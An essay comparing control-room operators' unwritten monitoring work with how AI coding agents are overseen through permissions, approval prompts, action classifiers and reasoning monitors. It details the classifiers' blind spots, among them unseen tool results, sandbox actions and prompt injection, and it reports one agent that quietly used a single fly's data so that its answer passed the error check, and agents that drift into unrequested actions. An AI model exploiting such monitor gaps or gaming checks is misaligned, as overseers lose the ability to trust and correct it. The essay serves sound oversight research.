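# The unwritten work of control-room operators and whether the oversight of AI agents keeps it

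## The control room and the gap between written and actual work

Nuclear power stations, refineries and chemical works run largely under automatic control, and small crews of operators watch over them from a control room. Procedures and job descriptions set out what the operators should do, but researchers who have sat with them find that they also do a good deal of unwritten work, such as looking for trouble before an alarm sounds and deciding what to do when an instruction does not fit. Companies now hand tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems that receive a goal, plan the steps and carry them out with software tools. The people who oversee these agents are also watching an automatic process that mostly runs well. It is hard to judge whether their oversight includes anything like the operators' unwritten work without knowing what that work consists of and how good the evidence for it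 is.

### The plant, its automatics and its crew

In an automated plant, machines make most of the moment-to-moment adjustments. A controller compares a measured value, such as the water level in a tank, with a target and opens or closes a valve to reduce the difference. Longer automatic sequences start and stop whole systems in the right order. How much is automated varies with what the plant is doing. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) noted in *Ironies of Automation* that a plant may run and shut down automatically while people still start it up by hand and deal with abnormal conditions.

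One example is a nuclear plant on the Brazilian coast. Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal (2006), in *Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation*, followed its crews at work, and Carvalho, Santos and Vidal (2008), in *Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies*, described its control room in detail. The plant has a 1,350-megawatt pressurised water reactor, in which high-pressure water carries heat from the core around a closed primary circuit to steam generators. There it boils water in a separate secondary circuit, and the steam drives the turbine. The plant began operating in 2000, but construction had taken so long that most of its control equipment had been bought about twenty years earlier.

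Five people run the control room on each shift. The shift supervisor is responsible for the safety and efficiency of the plant and signs the permits that maintenance staff need before they start a job. The foreman reports to the supervisor and directs the other three. The reactor operator controls the reactor and its safety systems, the secondary circuit operator controls the steam side, and the panel operator watches the auxiliary equipment boards. All but the panel operator hold a licence. The supervisors and foremen had more than ten years of experience, while some reactor operators were recruits in their early twenties with a year and a half in the job.

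The crew works from written, step-by-step procedures. In this plant they are on paper and in English, which is not the operators' first language. Each procedure opens with a flowchart. Its boxes expand into further flowcharts and finally into instructions for single actions, with checklists to complete. The foreman reads the steps aloud. The operators confirm what they have heard, look at the controls, act if necessary and report back.

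An alarm is a signal that a measured value has crossed a limit fixed in advance. The Brazilian control room has two independent alarm systems. One uses illuminated tiles and sounds on the desk, and the other lists messages on a monitor. According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a good alarm directs the operator's attention to a condition that needs timely assessment or action, and it has a defined response. Even a good alarm leaves the operator much to work out. Stanton's *Alarm initiated activities* gives the example of an alarm for an overheating pump. The pump may be faulty, the vessel that feeds it may be empty, the pipe may be blocked or leaking, or someone may have left a valve closed, and the right action depends on the cause.

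An alarm limit can also be sensible in one state of the plant and pointless in another. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary gives the example of low pressure, which is a warning sign in normal operation but expected during a cold shutdown. An alarm that calls for no action in the plant's present state is a nuisance alarm. Some alarm systems suppress these automatically, but the Brazilian one did not, so a change of state could set off many of them. According to HSE, staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion there in 1994.

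An interlock is an automatic device that goes further than an alarm by blocking or forcing an action when a set condition holds. The NRC glossary uses the word only for features that make operators take steps in a fixed order, and calls a feature that prevents harmful inputs a lockout. The wider sense used here covers both. One interlock in the Brazilian plant cuts off a cooling circuit when the pressure in the primary circuit rises past 34 bar. Somebody chose that limit years before the shift on which it takes effect. Control rooms still have operators because every alarm limit and every step in a procedure is also chosen that far ahead.

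### The tasks that designers leave over

Bainbridge's paper is five pages long and remains a standard starting point; *The ironies of human factors* (2025) opens with it. She begins by attributing to designers the view that operators are unreliable and inefficient, and that a good design would do without them. She raises two problems with this view. First, designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. She gives no figures, explaining that the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish. Second, designers can remove only the tasks they know how to automate, so the operator keeps the rest. Bainbridge calls the result "an arbitrary collection of tasks", since nobody had put it together as a job or given much thought to the support it would need.

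Most of the operator's remaining work is watching the automatic system and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it goes wrong. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm system therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm system is faulty. The classic remedy is to make the operator keep a log, but Bainbridge thought it a poor one because people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

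Bainbridge's stronger argument is that a person who monitors a computer's decisions has an impossible task. If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person can, using more variables and more exact criteria, so no person can verify in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge, at some higher level, whether the result looks acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because they thought human judgement inadequate for the decision, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

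Someone who runs a process by hand gradually builds up predictions and provisional decisions about what it will do next. Bainbridge mentions operators who came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process. A person who has only been watching takes over without that preparation, and with skills dulled by disuse. Procedures cannot make up the difference because they do not cover every possibility. Bainbridge observed that plants drill operators in following instructions and then rely on them for the intelligence that the instructions lack.

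This argument rests on other people's experiments and has no field data of its own. Bainbridge also qualifies it by noting that people keep some tasks engineers could automate, either because the product does not justify the cost or because the public would not accept a hazardous system with no human in it. Stanton accordingly writes of tasks that engineers cannot or dare not automate. Tasks left to the operator because of cost can pass to a machine once it is cheap enough, but those nobody could specify are more likely to be lost unnoticed when a machine replaces the operator, because the people making the change have no description of them.

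### Written and unwritten work

Written work is the task as procedures, rules and designers describe it. Unwritten work is what operators do to keep a plant running safely beyond what any procedure, job description or display design requires. French-speaking ergonomists have long made much the same distinction between "prescribed" and "real" work. The ergonomist François Daniellou records a later correction, that the prescription is itself part of the real work, because operators have to deal with it like any other feature of the plant. The Brazilian foreman, who spends much of a shutdown reading instructions aloud, is a fair example.

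*Analysis of Activities, Tasks and Work Systems* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, gives ordinary reasons why actual work differs from written procedures. Strategies vary between operators and within the same operator, surroundings change, random events occur, and planners may not have known the conditions under which people would carry out the task. Carvalho and colleagues make a stronger claim, drawn from the French literature, that procedures work partly because operators complete them. They quote De Terssac, who found that operators "fill out the blanks" and comply with what the procedures only imply. They also cite Hatchuel's point that when an operator juggles several competing activities and still finishes on time, the people who developed the procedure take this as proof that its content and timing were correct. Successful unwritten work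 therefore tends to hide the fact that it was needed.

Mendoza, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The realities of procedure deviance*, roughly estimated the gap at a large chemical company. They asked 26 people who used procedures every day how often they departed from them, and 13 administrators how often they thought users did so. The users' average answer was 30.8 per cent and the administrators' was 19.8 per cent. The three administrators who relied on internal error reports gave an average of 5 per cent. The exact figures are unreliable because they are guesses by a small number of people, the answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent, and all the users worked at a single site. But the estimates from administrators who consulted the written record were, on average, the furthest below the users' own, as Hatchuel's point would lead one to expect.

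Departing from a procedure is different from doing unwritten work. One user in that study reordered the steps of a loading job to do everything at ground level first, which saves effort but doesn't protect anything. An operator who checks a gauge that no instruction mentions is doing unwritten work without departing from any procedure. In *Can we ever imagine how work is done?*, the safety researcher Hollnagel distinguishes "work-as-imagined" from "work-as-done" and leaves open whether the difference is a problem. Sometimes it clearly is. Mendoza and colleagues cite an international survey of operators in which deviations correlated directly with incidents and near misses.

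Good departures from written procedure can be hard to distinguish from bad ones. Ashraf, Jei and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Analysis Technique*, used hard-hat cameras to film work in a training simulator of an offshore oil platform. The task was to flush a column attached to a vessel that separates oil, water and gas, so that operators could trust the fluid levels on display. Of the sixteen written steps, the worker did two in reverse order and apparently left out the last, which was to dispose of the drained fluid. The worker also opened a vent quickly instead of slowly, as instructed. The flushing succeeded without incident. This does not show that the vent instruction was superfluous, because it presumably guards against something that seldom happens.

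Field studies describe several forms of unwritten work. Operators do active monitoring, searching for information because of what they know about the plant, without waiting for a signal. They notice odd signs that no alarm covers. They settle exceptions, which are situations that the procedure does not cover or in which following it would defeat its purpose. They devise workarounds, departing from the intended way of using a system to get past an obstacle and reach the goal. They keep one another informed during the shift and at the handover, when one crew passes its work and knowledge to the next. All of this draws on operating skill and on tacit knowledge, which a person uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot.

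### How researchers study it

Questionnaires miss knowledge that people have not put into words, so researchers observe the work. For the 2006 paper, Carvalho and colleagues observed operators for 40 hours: 12 during a planned reactor shutdown, 6 during tests before startup, 6 during startup and 16 in a training simulator. They observed three crews in the plant and two others in the simulator. Up to four analysts stood in the control room, each following one licensed operator. Three fixed cameras filmed the room, and each licensed operator carried a small recorder in a pocket. After each period, the analysts interviewed the shift supervisor about the critical decisions, asking which cues had mattered, what the goal had been, whether other options had come up and whether the situation had reminded the supervisor of an earlier one.

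The analysts then searched their notes for "micro-incidents", events that disrupt normal operation and push a crew off its prescribed course. They matched each one to the recorded conversation and coded who raised the problem, who joined in, what they were trying to achieve and how long the decision took.

The 2008 paper focuses on displays and alarms and draws on about 24 hours of observation in the plant, over three shifts, plus simulator sessions. The earlier paper's plant hours also add up to 24, and both papers include the same incidents and much of the same dialogue. They almost certainly rest on one set of plant observations and should count as one piece of evidence.

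This kind of observation reveals what records do not. Operators in the Brazilian plant did not discuss their shortcuts formally because they expected to be blamed if an accident followed. They passed a useful trick to colleagues only when the same situation came up again. The cameras also recorded behaviour that nobody would think to report. During the start of one shutdown, the foreman, whose nominal job was to read out the procedure, visited the two main operators' workstations nearly 40 times in two hours.

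The ILO Encyclopaedia article treats what people say and do unprompted while they work as better evidence than their later accounts, which suffer from poor memory and a tendency to supply tidy reasons. What goes on in an operator's mind always has to be inferred. The recorded conversations are therefore good evidence, and the coded goals and reasons are weaker because the analysts frequently had to infer them. The article also describes a study that shows why interviews alone can mislead. Engineers and operators each started up a thermoelectric power plant. Interviews and questionnaires showed that the two groups differed greatly in theoretical knowledge and that some operators misunderstood how parts of the process were connected. But the two groups performed about equally well, and the operators took more variables into account and checked more often.

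Carvalho and colleagues do not claim to have tested hypotheses or to generalise statistically, and they note that field studies in working nuclear plants are rare. The study has other limits. They chose shutdown and startup because the workload is highest then, so they observed no quiet nights at full power, when Bainbridge's problem of vigilance should be at its worst. They also selected disruptions for analysis. The plant had old instruments and a poor alarm system, which may have created some unwritten work that a better design would have made unnecessary.

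Nobody in that control room could see how the same shutdown would have gone without the crew's improvisations. Carvalho and colleagues conclude that operators with a good grasp of the situation can intervene safely outside the rules, and their evidence is largely that the plant came through safely. But a plant with several layers of protection will also survive many poor decisions. Accident investigations have the opposite bias, because they start from failures and, as Ashraf and colleagues point out, overlook the adaptations that worked. Simulators partly solve this problem, because trainers can run the same fault with and without a given intervention. But trainers can only simulate faults that somebody has already thought of, and operators' unwritten work is supposed to matter most when a fault is unanticipated.

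## How AI agents are overseen

### From a goal to a result

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent decides for itself how to reach a goal. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes the agent's work as a loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts the plan and repeats until it finishes or needs to ask a person something. In one example, an agent files receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim through the employer's expense system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may recognise that it doesn't know the cap and ask the user whether it may fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. If the user agrees, the agent uses the policy to adjust its plan and continues.

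Four components produce this behaviour, and people can set limits at each. The model interprets the goal and chooses the steps. The harness gives the model instructions and guardrails, such as a rule against filing expenses without confirmation. The tools, such as email or expense software, let the agent act, and the environment determines which files and systems it can reach. An agent may also hand parts of a job to subagents, other agents that work in parallel.

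The user of an agent delegates judgement as well as labour. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, calls the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did the "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent can misread the goal, plan badly for the right goal, or depart from a good plan when a tool fails. An observer in a power station can compare the crew's work with a written procedure that somebody else prepared. An agent often starts from a sentence or two and writes its own procedure as it goes, so an overseer may have little to compare its steps with except a guess at what the user wanted.

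### The designs in use

The best-documented oversight designs belong to two agents that write and run code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Eight designs were in use at the end of 2026, and most products combine several of them.

| Design | What it sees | When it acts | What it can do | Who hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings and permissions | The kind of action, and the file, command or address involved | Before an action, under rules that someone fixed earlier | Allow, refuse or require a prompt | The agent; the user only if a rule requires a prompt |
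| Plan review | The steps the agent proposes | Before the agent changes anything | Approve, edit or send back | The user |
| Approval prompt | One proposed action | Before that action, while the agent waits | Allow or refuse | The user |
| Action classifier | The proposed action and part of the session's record | Before an action that the settings have not resolved | Allow or block | The agent; the user after a block or several blocks, depending on the product |
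| Reasoning monitor | The agent's written reasoning and its use of tools | During or after the work | Raise an alert, which can lead to a halt | The developer's safety and security staff |
| Question from the agent | Whatever the agent recognises as uncertain | When the agent chooses | Hand one decision to a person | The user |
| Stop control | Whatever the person is watching, or a count of refusals | At any moment during the work | Interrupt, redirect or halt | The user |
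| After-the-fact review | The output and, if the reviewer opens it, the record of steps | Once the work is done | Correct, reject or order a rerun | The reviewer |

Most of the oversight comes from settings and goes largely unseen. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and runs in a sandbox, which the operating system enforces and which typically confines the agent to the current project folder. Users also choose whether Codex prompts them for approval before every command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, or never. Like an alarm limit in a plant, each of these settings reflects what somebody expected before the work began. Users can add written guidance about the task, but Passi and Singh describe a dilemma. A user who gives little guidance leaves the agent to guess at the method, while one who gives a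 great deal does much of the work that the agent was supposed to take over.

Plan review lets users exercise judgement while they can still change the whole course of the work. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, which the user can edit directly before approving it. Users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of requests to allow a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible. However, some of these rejections are probably ordinary requests for revision, because the option for turning down a plan is labelled "No, keep planning". An approved plan also does not bind the agent to every detail, since plans often change as the work proceeds.

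A person answering an approval prompt has a different causal role from someone watching a display. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person to a gate if the process needs their consent, and to a switch if they can step in but their absence changes nothing. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user is a gate for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A prompt that users approve 97% of the time may still be useful if nearly all the requested actions are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users have stopped reading. Anthropic has more direct evidence from a trial in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

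An action classifier approves or refuses an agent's actions in place of a person. OpenAI's version for Codex, Auto-review, uses a second agent to review requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted a person 720 times instead of three, though the proportions depend on the settings and the kind of work.

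The reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions could act there or write a request that looks harmless. They therefore recommend additional monitors, including ones that read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. OpenAI also monitors its own staff's coding agents. IT Brief Australia reports that over five months this system covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of which staff had triggered deliberately to test it. The checks took place after the event. In August 2026 OpenAI was expanding its monitoring of reasoning, with a rule that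 a flagged process halts unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. These alerts go to specialists who did not set the task and may know little about it, whereas a control-room alarm sounds in front of the crew running the plant.

The agent can also stop and ask a person. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Anthropic reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. This is the only design in which the agent chooses when to involve a person, but an agent that has confidently misunderstood the goal has no reason to ask.

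With a stop control, the user has to decide when to stop the agent. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it promised users that they could "easily interrupt, take over the browser, or stop tasks at any point". Passi and Singh quote this promise and object that a pause button doesn't help people who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Some stops are automatic. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex ends its current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews.

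Many teams now put their human effort into reviewing agents' work after it is done. Nuro, which Anthropic presents as a customer, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers find finished pull requests in the morning. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to inspect before merging them into the shared code. Another AI may also inspect the changes. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* describes how Codex posts its findings on a pull request and, if asked, fixes the faults. Rejecting a pull request keeps bad code out, but it cannot bring back data that the agent sent elsewhere while writing the code.

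The output also may not show how the agent reached it. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analyses. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. It used a single fly instead. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error, and the laboratory discovered the shortcut only by going through the agent's steps. Going through the steps can be a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

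### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is Anthropic's action classifier. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, except for users who had already set a different default. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through the API still had to opt in. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, provided the user had a recent version. This did not apply to organisations with Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law. Scripts that run Claude Code with nobody present start in Manual mode, which blocks any action that needs approval unless the script's owner has arranged for it in advance.

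Most of what the agent does never reaches the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends permissions broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, which many users had written for convenience. Next, it allows actions that only read, along with edits to files in the working folder, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. Certain protected files are exceptions, and the user gets a prompt the first time the agent tries to read something outside the working folder. The classifier checks the remaining actions, including most shell commands, requests to websites and attempts to launch subagents.

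Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check, which has two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word verdict. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. But the second stage also allows some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

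The classifier reads the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes, leaving out simple lookups. According to the current documentation it also reads the project's file of standing instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code shows it whether there is any such work to lose. The classifier does not read the results that tools return, or the agent's own explanations. (Anthropic documents this for checks that Claude Code sends out itself; in many sessions Anthropic's server now does the reviewing.)

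Anthropic deliberately withholds the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier. An explanation may be a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had implicitly agreed, and Anthropic wanted the classifier to judge what the agent did, regardless of what the agent said about it. Tool results can carry a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page or file to hijack the agent. When Anthropic tried including both kinds of text, the classifier did worse on a collection of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. When Anthropic showed it only the actions, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

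The classifier receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action but not the results of the agent's tool calls, much like a shift supervisor who has heard the order and can see a hand moving towards a valve but can't see the gauges. If the agent proposes to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. A separate probe scans incoming results for prompt injections and adds a warning for the agent when it finds one. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex does read tool outputs, along with the agent's visible messages, and can look things up for itself, though OpenAI notes that it rarely does. Neither the classifier nor the Codex reviewer reads the agent's hidden reasoning.

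The classifier follows a long list of default rules on what to block, such as sending sensitive data outside the project, releasing software to the public or irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Users can add to the rules in ordinary conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to send code to the shared repository until that person withdraws the instruction. But the classifier finds such instructions by rereading the conversation at each check, so they can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session. Permission has to be specific, so a user who wants to allow a forced overwrite of a shared branch must name both the operation and the branch.

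When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, which in most sessions is only the name of the rule. The agent is supposed to look for a safer route without trying to get around the block. The user sees a notification and can open a list of recent blocks to approve a retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in the session, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the prompted action. In a run with nobody to ask, the blocked action does not happen and the agent keeps working.

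Bainbridge asked who would notice when an alarm system was faulty. Claude Code's auto mode partly addresses this by refusing an action if the classifier returns no verdict. But if the classifier wrongly allows an action, it goes ahead like any other, without a notification. The classifier also checks a subagent's task before it starts, its actions while it works, and its record and report at the end. If something looks wrong in the final check, the report still goes to the agent that commissioned it, with a warning at the top, so another AI sees the warning first.

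Auto mode also discourages the agent from stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them. It therefore limits another of the designs in the table while also removing the approval prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What the law and researchers ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance. They must be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily. They must also be able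 to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Whether a coding agent is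 high-risk depends on its use, not on its being an agent.

The duty to detect anomalies comes closer to operators' unwritten work than anything in the designs above. But Article 14 requires that systems be designed so that people can notice when something is wrong, and a system could meet that requirement even while nobody was watching it.

Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight:

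- Knowledge is an adequate understanding of what the agent can do, where its limits are and how it tends to fail.
- Observation means seeing and being able to interpret the intermediate steps, assumptions and use of tools, as well as the final output.
- Control is the ability to direct the agent's work, for example by restricting its data or forbidding a course of action.
- Intervention means pausing, redirecting, reversing or shutting down the agent before errors build up.

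They argue that intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control, but that the builders of the agents they observed concentrate on intervention, and sometimes control, and neglect the other two. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done. Their fieldwork supports this argument best for review after the fact, because the laboratory team studied the records after running its agents and did not watch them continuously. In the fly case, the researchers needed both observation, through the record of steps, and knowledge of why a biologist averages each fly separately.

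By these standards, auto mode gives users plenty of control through rules and stated boundaries, and they can intervene at any time. Observation depends on their initiative. They can read the session's record, but nothing gives them a reason to as long as the classifier keeps allowing actions.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation must explicitly assign to people and train them for. Some overseers would correct single outputs as they appear, others would look for trouble across many tasks, and others would enforce regulations and contracts. In this framework, monitoring means comparing a system's behaviour with benchmarks such as performance thresholds, legal standards or professional norms. Clear assignment is a sensible way to keep everyone from assuming that somebody else is watching. But nobody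 had assigned the Brazilian foreman to keep visiting his colleagues' workstations, and it is hard to say what benchmark he was applying. An organisation could fill every role in the framework and still have nobody who makes such visits, unless its professional norms encouraged them.

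## Monitoring as a search for what matters

The Brazilian foreman visited the other operators' workstations without being prompted by an alarm. The visits look like active monitoring, which begins with what a person knows about the plant. For example, an operator who knows that one of two cooling pumps is out for repair will check the other more often, along with the temperatures that would rise if it failed, even though nothing on the panel has changed.

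In a vigilance task, by contrast, a person watches a mostly uneventful display for a rare signal that somebody has described beforehand. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention comes from experiments of this kind. Replacing operators with a machine that never tires would be pure gain if they only kept watch between alarms. But if they spend much of that time searching, the machine takes over less of the job than it seems to, because somebody still has to decide what is worth looking for.

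### What the field studies found

In the 1990s Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns studied whether monitoring on an ordinary shift is more like an active process or a vigilance task. Roth explained in *'Finishing the Interface Design'* that researchers widely accepted that monitoring was active in an emergency, but commonly assumed that normal operation was placid and closer to a vigilance task. The team observed and interviewed operators at two Canadian nuclear plants during normal operation, looking in particular for techniques that nobody had documented. One control room was older and had almost entirely hard-wired analogue instruments, while the other was newer and had slightly more computer-based equipment.

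The team concluded that monitoring in both plants was better described as problem-solving than as vigilance. In their main paper, published in 2000, Mumaw and colleagues wrote that the difficulty was picking out relevant findings against a noisy background. On the vigilance view, the difficulty would have been noticing a faint sign against a quiet background.

Control rooms can be noisy. Honeywell's *Synopsis* of a 1997 engineering colloquium reports that Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, averaged 730 "alert" alarms and another 5,970 "information" alarms a day. That is about one alarm every thirteen seconds, so an operator who simply waited for a signal would not usually have had to wait long. The plant was trying to reduce the number, and a count of alarms is only a rough guide to how hard the operators' work was.

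Relevance is hard to judge because it depends on things the instrument does not measure. A falling tank level is unremarkable if a colleague is draining the tank, but may mean a leak if nobody is. To tell the difference, the operator has to know what work is under way, what the level was an hour ago and what else would be changing if there were a leak.

The researchers then went to a plant with more automation and more computer-based displays. In *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001) report observing eleven operators there for about 88 hours in total. The operators used many of the same strategies as those in the older control rooms, though they carried most of them out through different behaviour. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* gives the same number of operators and hours, so it almost certainly describes the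 same observations and adds detail but not independent confirmation.

The Brazilian evidence came from a plant with old instruments, but the follow-up suggests that active monitoring is more than a way of coping with old equipment. In the more modern control room, it changed form rather than fading. But all three Canadian control rooms are now decades old. *Initial Operating Experiences in a Digital Control Room* (2024) describes a Finnish nuclear unit, in operation since 2023, where operators control the process through a fully digital interface. The Canadian studies cannot show how much of the old pattern survives there.

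Written instructions also cover some active monitoring. In *Monitoring the Main Control Panels* (1993), a standard for its own facilities, the US Department of Energy asks staff to scan the panels frequently, with an emphasis on trends, to detect problems early. An operator who never checked the panels between alarms would be breaking that instruction. The instruction does not specify which of the many trends deserve attention on a given day, and it does not mention altering the panel to make them easier to follow.

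### How operators finish the design

Operators change their displays to monitor better, which Roth calls "finishing the design." The phrase fairly implies that designers deliver an unfinished product, because they cannot know which pump will be running warm on a given night. An operator might begin a shift knowing that one pump is running warm and that somebody is about to drain a tank.

The operator may start by removing changes that mean nothing. A reading that hovers around its alarm limit can set off the same alarm repeatedly, and the operator has to look each time. Removing these repeats makes the next alarm more informative. It can also hide a real problem, so this part of finishing the design overlaps with the workarounds operators use to silence alarms.

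Next, the operator makes the important value stand out. Mumaw and colleagues describe operators who left open the door of a chart recorder, an instrument that draws a reading on a moving strip of paper. The designer had put the door there to cover the paper, but an open door is easy to spot in a row of identical recorders with their doors shut. The open door is also a reminder to anyone who passes the panel that somebody wanted that chart watched.

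Operators also create information that the designers did not provide. Where alarm limits are adjustable, the operator in the example can move the tank's limit to just above the level at which the draining should stop. The alarm, which was designed to signal a fault, then signals that the draining is nearly finished. The operator can stop checking the tank and attend to the warm pump instead. The operator does a good deal of thinking before the alarm sounds, and the alarm record will show none of it.

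Finally, according to *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, operators regulate how much they have to watch so that their workload stays manageable. The operator in the example might put off a routine test until the tank is empty, or ask a colleague to watch the pump. Participants in a vigilance experiment can't do this, because the experimenter sets the pace.

How operators finish the design depends on the type of control room. A hard-wired panel shows the same readings in the same places whatever the plant is doing, so operators have to add something, such as an open door, to fit it to the day's work. A computer-based control room offers far more arrangements than anyone needs, so operators have to narrow them down. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* adds that this takes more knowledge of the interface, as distinct from the plant.

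That extra work can be a burden. For a 2002 NRC report, *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*, O'Hara, Brown and colleagues drew on published research, interviews with experts, visits to seven process-control facilities and two simulator studies. They note that an advanced control room may have hundreds or thousands of displays, but operators can see only a few at once. They found that calling up and arranging displays took attention away from the plant, and that operators under heavy workload did less of it and so failed to retrieve information that might have been important. Operators may therefore stop finishing the design when they have the most to keep track of.

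The Canadian studies are good evidence that operators do these things in control rooms of different ages, but weaker evidence that the plants were safer as a result. The researchers watched normal operation, in which serious trouble is rare, and had no comparison group of operators who left their displays unchanged.

### How developers watch their agents

A software developer who uses a coding agent also faces a noisy background, a stream of commands, file changes and explanations, most of them unremarkable. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they deal with it. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and nearly all 17 used agents at least several times a week.

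The developers described four forms of oversight. They set limits before giving the agent a task, for instance by listing things it must never delete. They planned the work with the agent, often splitting it into pieces small enough to test separately. Some watched the agent as it worked, and they reviewed its output afterwards. The interviewers had asked about the periods before, during and after the agent's work, which partly explains why the answers divide so neatly.

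Several of these habits resemble finishing the design. One developer has the agent follow every function call in a large set of changes and draw a diagram of how data flows through the code, which makes it easier to see whether the main components are there and properly connected. The diagram was the developer's idea, not a product feature. Splitting a task into small pieces lets a developer regulate their workload. Another developer constantly revises a file of standing instructions for the agent and considers it the most important asset in the setup.

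Almost all of this happens before the agent starts or after it stops. The developers rarely monitored an agent while it worked, and most never set out to read its reasoning. When they noticed trouble during a run, they relied on indirect cues, such as an unusually long running time or an unusual number of exchanges. One had learned that after half an hour to an hour an agent tended to start doing things nobody had asked for. This is active monitoring on a small scale, because the developer uses running time as a warning sign even though no designer set it up as one.

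The developers had reasons for not watching their agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the tasks were small, finished quickly and were easy to check at the end. Intervening halfway also did not work well. One developer found that a redirected agent failed to get back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. A control-room operator cannot return the plant to an earlier state and start again, so catching a deviation early matters more there than it does for a developer who can discard the work. The case for not watching is weaker for long tasks, and weaker still for actions that nobody can undo.

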